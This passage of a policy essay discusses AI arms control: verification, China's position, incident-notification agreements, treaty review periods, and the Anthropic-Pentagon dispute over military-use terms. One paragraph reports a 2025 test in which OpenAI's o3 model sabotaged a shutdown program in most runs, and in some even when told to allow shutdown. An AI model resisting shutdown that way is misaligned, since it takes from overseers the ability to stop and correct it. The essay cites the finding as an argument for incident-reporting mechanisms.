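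Cheating would also bring less advantage under most rules of this kind. A state that secretly set its drones to hunt people would gain little until it used them, and its enemy could then examine the wreckage and retaliate in kind. Secret automation of nuclear launches is a more serious worry, because other states might not discover it in time. But a government that keeps people in charge of its own missiles does so partly for its own safety, and that reason would remain if its rival cheated.

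China's behaviour does not fit the theory well either. If Beijing saw AI arms control as a way to constrain the United States, it should have been eager to sign, but it refused to sign the last two summit statements on responsible military AI. It also abstained in October when the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee called for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Dodge and Hochberg point to China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which they read as a bid to write the rules. The proposal is a good reason to examine Chinese drafts carefully, but not to refuse every agreement.

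Dodge and Hochberg's alternative shares a weakness with the treaties they reject, because American officials can't keep chips out of China without knowing where the chips go. They themselves describe an alleged fraud over servers in Singapore and Chinese attempts to rent restricted chips through cloud services. The ban will fail if officials can't trace exported chips, and if they can trace them well enough to enforce it, inspectors could use similar methods to support a treaty. China's own chips would be a problem for either approach.

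Faster American progress in AI would not prevent accidents. Dodge and Hochberg cite a 2025 test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a program meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. The tests were contrived and the model is now old, but if such behaviour worries them, they have reason to want a way for rivals to report a runaway system, which greater speed would not provide.

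### Rules for an unknown balance

A cap on quantity is risky while nobody knows whether AI will favour attack or defence, because the same cap can help or harm depending on the situation. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws illustrates this. Suppose governments limited AI so that each side's chance of finding any given flaw fell from 0.9 to 0.5, in a system with 100 flaws. If defenders repaired everything they found in time, the cap would raise the number of flaws an attacker could use from nine to 25. If they repaired only half of what they found in time, the cap would lower the number from 49.5 to 37.5. To tell whether the cap made anyone safer, negotiators would have to know how quickly hospitals and factories install repairs.

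Other kinds of rule depend less on the answer:

| Type of rule | If AI favours attack | If AI favours defence |
|---|---|---|
| **Limit on use**, such as no attacks on hospital networks | It protects people whom defences cannot protect. | It costs attackers little, since most such attacks would fail anyway. |
| **Notice of incidents**, such as a drone that fires without an order | It is most valuable, because the victim may feel pressure to strike back at once. | It is still useful, but there is more time to investigate. |
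| **Time-limited terms with a review** | Governments can tighten the terms. | Governments can relax them. |
| **Cap on quantity**, such as a maximum number of drones | It may prevent a dangerous race, if anyone can check it. | It may leave states with too few drones to defend themselves. |

Changes in technology can undermine limits on use. Before the First World War, maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew on board before sinking the ship. Germany tried at first to comply, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. A durable limit has to cover something that armed forces can give up without endangering themselves, such as attacks on hospitals. They could not safely give up AI guidance for drones.

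Lamberth and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement", which would adapt the Incidents at Sea Agreement to unmanned vessels. They concede that a software update could change a vessel's behaviour overnight, but nearby crews would see the difference.

The American-Chinese channel set up in September still has no definition of an incident. A workable definition could begin with two events that both governments would want to hear about quickly: a weapon firing without an order, and an AI agent entering another country's critical infrastructure without authorisation. Spies would never report their own intrusions, so the second category would mostly cover accidents by companies.

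How long an agreement should last depends on what it limits. Lamberth and Scharre report that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. If other AI improved at the same pace, a compute ceiling meant to block a particular ability would be about 2.5 times too high after one year. After five years, the term of the 1972 limits on missiles, it would be about 100 times too high. A compute limit would therefore need a review every year, while a ban on automated nuclear launches would not need an expiry date.

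Even careful forecasts can go wrong quickly. In 2023 Lamberth and Scharre expected that American export controls, if successful, would shut China out of the most advanced AI. China's best models are now only months behind the best public ones.

Expiry dates are risky because a treaty's limits can lapse before the parties agree on new ones, as New START's did. One solution is to keep the old terms in force until the parties agree on replacements, while allowing any party to leave after six months' notice. Governments could then correct mistakes in the treaty without losing all its limits because a negotiation ran late.

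### Whether companies must be bound

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has tested whether a company alone can limit the military use of AI. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still barred Claude from use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

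Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the sequence from the court record. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new terms. The company refused on 26 February, two days before the war with Iran began. According to MeriTalk, President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk" in Pentagon systems, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

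Anthropic sued, with mixed results so far. A judge ruled in its favour in August (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposed companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, and Morse thought the full court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

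The Pentagon reasonably objects to a supplier deciding which lawful operations American forces may carry out, especially during a war. Anthropic's concern is also reasonable, because without its terms only the law would limit how the Pentagon used Claude, and no treaty yet bans fully autonomous weapons as such.

Whoever wins in court, one company's terms are a poor substitute for arms control, because they cannot stop the Pentagon from buying another company's model and China could not rely on a promise that exists only in an American contract. Shaw and colleagues write that states have become less dominant in governing such technologies. That may be true of decisions about what to build, but the government has shown that it can make it very expensive for a company to refuse military uses.

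The phrase "any lawful use" in contracts suggests a better way to bind suppliers. If the United States accepted a binding ban on a particular use, that use would become unlawful and these contracts would no longer permit it. No company would have to sign anything or risk losing government business. A voluntary pledge would not have this effect. Although legal status may matter little between enemies, as Lamberth and Scharre found, it matters a great deal between a government and its suppliers.

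Arms control has to bind companies when the danger comes from releasing a model, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Ferguson's agreement among companies would fail if even one capable developer stayed out. Goldstein reports in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that Anthropic is urging its rivals to pursue a form of AI arms control. Rivals may suspect that a leading company wants rules that preserve its lead, which is one reason to leave the decision to governments.

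Governments can act quickly when they want to. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and the company withdrew them. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare. In a later version of their article, Dodge and Hochberg complain that the order did not make clear whether it covered the models themselves or only their use. An agreement on releases would require Washington and Beijing to have the power to restrict their own companies' models, and to publish the tests a model must pass before its developer can release the weights.
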